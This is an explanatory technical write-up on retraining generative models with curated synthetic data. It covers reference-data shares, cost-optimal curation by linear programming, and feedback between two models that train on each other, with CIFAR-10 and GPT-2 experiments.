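| Reference share for a single limit | τ = 1 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
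| Theorem 3.9 (sufficient) | 99.72% | 99.99999999% |
| Same proof with tighter constants, pools of four (sufficient) | 80% | 89% |
| Ten idealised classes, very large pools (exact) | 22% | 57% |

The idealised loop therefore needs a substantial share of reference data, though far less than the theorem requires. With half reference data and τ = 5, it could end with either about 50 per cent airplanes, about 50 per cent cats, or an even mixture of all ten classes, depending on where it started.

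### What the retraining experiments tested

Wei and colleagues retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10 for 20 rounds. Without reference data, the share of airplanes rose from about 10 to over 95 per cent when the initial preferences favoured airplanes, and cats became dominant in the same way when the initial preferences favoured cats. With 90 per cent reference data, the classes stayed close to equally common whichever class was initially preferred.

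These runs are a poor test of drifting preferences, because β was only 0.01. After 20 rounds, 82 per cent of the initial preference vector remained, and a fixed reward would have produced the same winners. The agreement between the two runs with reference data is also weak evidence for a single limit, because under exact retraining the shared 90 per cent alone keeps the two models within a total variation distance of 0.1.

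A run with β = 0.3 and no reference data shows the feedback more clearly. Preferences soon moved toward the model's output, which was still balanced, and this weakened selection for airplanes. Airplanes still became more common, which shifted preferences back toward them, and concentration resumed more slowly than with β = 0.01. None of the reported runs started with users who preferred one class and a model that mostly produced another, which is the case where preference drift could change which class comes to dominate.

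### Choosing the reference data

If the limit depends on the reference data, a developer can use that data to steer it. Wei and colleagues look for the cheapest reference data that keeps chosen features above a minimum level. The limit has no simple formula, so they use a worst case instead: the curated data might contain as little of a protected feature as possible. For classes with features at right angles, this gives the earlier lower limit of α p_ref on a class's share. To guarantee a share θ, the developer needs

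p_ref ≥ θ/α.

For a given α, both this condition and the cost are linear in the reference probabilities, so finding the cheapest mix is a linear program. A computer can solve it quickly, and the developer can repeat the calculation for a range of values of α.

In the main test, frogs, horses, ships and trucks each had to make up at least 8 per cent of the output. Reference images of these protected classes cost 25 to 30 units each, while those of airplanes and automobiles cost 1. The program includes just enough reference images of each protected class to meet the minimum and fills the rest of the reference share, α, with automobiles. A training set of 5,000 images therefore has about 400 reference images of each protected class whatever α is. Lowering α removes only automobile images, which cost little, so the cost per round falls only from 46,378 units at α = 0.8 to 44,043 at α = 0.33.

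When users initially preferred airplanes, the cheaper mix gave the protected classes shares of 8.4 to 11.3 per cent after 20 rounds. Uniform reference data with α = 0.8 also met the target but cost 65,600 units. Lowering α to 0.5 reduced the cost to 41,000 units, but all four classes then fell short of the target. A second design, with separate minimums between 5 and 15 per cent, also met all four of its targets.

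The formal result assumes the tiny curated shares of Theorem 3.9, but the lower limit holds without this assumption. However, the method protects only what the developer lists. The main design contained no reference images of birds, cats, deer or dogs, so it gave those classes no guarantee.

The guarantee can fail when retraining is inexact, as it did in a test with GPT-2 on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. The target was for 15 per cent of the model's output to be world news. GPT-2 had produced much less world news than its training data contained, so Wei and colleagues raised the target in the linear program to 40 per cent. World news then made up 44 per cent of the reference data, which supplied 90 per cent of each training set, but still only 14.04 per cent of the model's output. Uniform reference data, which cost a quarter less, resulted in 12 per cent.

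### Two models that train on each other

The reward can also stay fixed while models train on each other's outputs. Developers often train one language model on text generated by another, and images from many generators end up in the same web collections. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* studies two models that each retrain on a mixture of real data, unselected synthetic data and curated synthetic data. Part of each model's synthetic data comes from the other model, and each model has its own users with their own reward.

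The earlier results can be applied to an extreme case in which each model trains only on its curator's picks from the other model's outputs, with very large pools and exact retraining. The two curators then in effect take turns selecting, so both models converge on the outputs with the highest sum of rewards. If curator 1 selected more strongly, the limiting value of r₁ could rise or stay the same, but not fall. Stronger selection by curator 1 can therefore lower r₁ only if the second model does more than reselect the outputs it receives.

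The paper allows for this by working with the models' parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, instead of the probabilities of individual outputs. It assumes that each model's loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount and so has a single minimum. Let s₁ be an upper limit on how far the first model's best fit moves when the parameters that generate its training data move by one unit, and define s₂ likewise. The paper's condition for convergence at a geometric rate amounts to

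3s₁ + s₂ < 1 and s₁ + 3s₂ < 1.

If the two values are equal, they must be below 1/4. Real data does not depend on the models, so adding more of it lowers both values, and a large enough share guarantees a unique stable point. Neural networks do not have strongly convex losses, so the theorem is only a guide for them.

### How more curation can lower alignment

The paper defines a model's alignment, J₁ or J₂, as the mean reward of its outputs on a fixed set of test inputs. It then asks how the alignment at the stable point changes when the first model's training set contains slightly more curated data. The effect on J₁ is the self-influence, and the effect on J₂ is the cross-influence. Up to a positive factor, they are

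⟨∇J₁, S₁g⟩ and ⟨∇J₂, S₂Cg⟩.

Here g is the direction in which the curated data alone would move the first model, and ∇J₁ and ∇J₂ are the directions that improve the alignments J₁ and J₂ fastest. The matrix C converts a change in the first model into the change it causes in the second. S₁ and S₂ add the effects that keep passing back and forth between the models. Even if moving along g would improve J₁, moving along S₁g may not.

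An invented example shows how this happens. Two image models differ in warmth and saturation, and the first model's users want warm images. The images they pick are also more saturated, so extra curation raises both features by 1 in every round. The second model learns from the first, but turns each unit of saturation into 0.5 units of saturation and 0.8 units of coolness. The first model then learns from both the second model's images and the extra curation. The table gives the changes relative to the stable point before the extra curation.

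| Round | Model 1: warmth | Model 1: saturation | Model 2: warmth | Model 2: saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.5 | −1.2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 1.75 | −1.4 | 0.875 |
| Limit | −0.6 | 2.0 | −1.6 | 1.0 |

Extra curation looks successful after one round, but by the third round the first model's images are cooler than before. The second model's users gain from the cross-influence if they like cool images and lose if they like warm ones.

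Curation can also backfire more directly when much of the first model's curated data comes from the second model. Adding more of this data brings in more of the second model's style, and g itself may point away from what the first model's users want.

The paper illustrates a reversed self-influence with a text model and an image model, but with the numbers it uses, the loop would not converge. One pattern of deviations from the stable point reverses sign and grows by a factor of 1.64 each time it passes through both models. The invented example does converge, although it violates the paper's sufficient condition. When that condition holds and the losses are squared errors, feedback can turn g by at most about 19 degrees, so it can reverse the self-influence only if the cosine of the angle between g and ∇J₁ was already below 1/3. The formulas are derivatives at the stable point, so they predict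 the effect of small changes in curation but not of large ones.

### Experiments with interacting models

The paper's first test used two Gaussian models with 24 parameters each, whose stable point can be calculated exactly. The curated data favoured a direction that, before feedback, would have improved both models' alignment at every coupling strength. With weak coupling, more curation of the first model improved both models' alignment. With strong coupling, it still improved the first model's alignment but lowered the second's, so the cross-influence reversed even though the loop converged. The derivatives from the formulas matched the exact ones.

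The second test used two diffusion models trained on CIFAR-10, one with a reward for warm colours and the other for cool ones. Each round began with 8,000 images per model, half real and half curated. Adding 2,000 curated images for the warm model raised its curated share to 60 per cent. This extra curation improved the warm model's alignment when at most 30 per cent of its synthetic data came from the cool model, but reduced it in a setting where the share was larger. When all the cool model's synthetic data came from the warm model, extra curation of the warm model reduced the cool model's alignment.

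The extra images also reduced the warm model's share of real data from 50 to 40 per cent, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of curation. The rewards were extreme too. In several settings, many images became blurry patches of nearly uniform colour whose original class was no longer recognisable. The experiment shows that more curation can backfire, but not how often it would with ordinary preferences.

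The last test paired two small language models, one that summarised long articles and one that paraphrased short texts. Each trained only on data the other generated. Their rewards on their own tasks hardly changed, but their rewards on the other model's kind of input improved. A developer who tested each model only on its own task would have missed most of the other model's influence.
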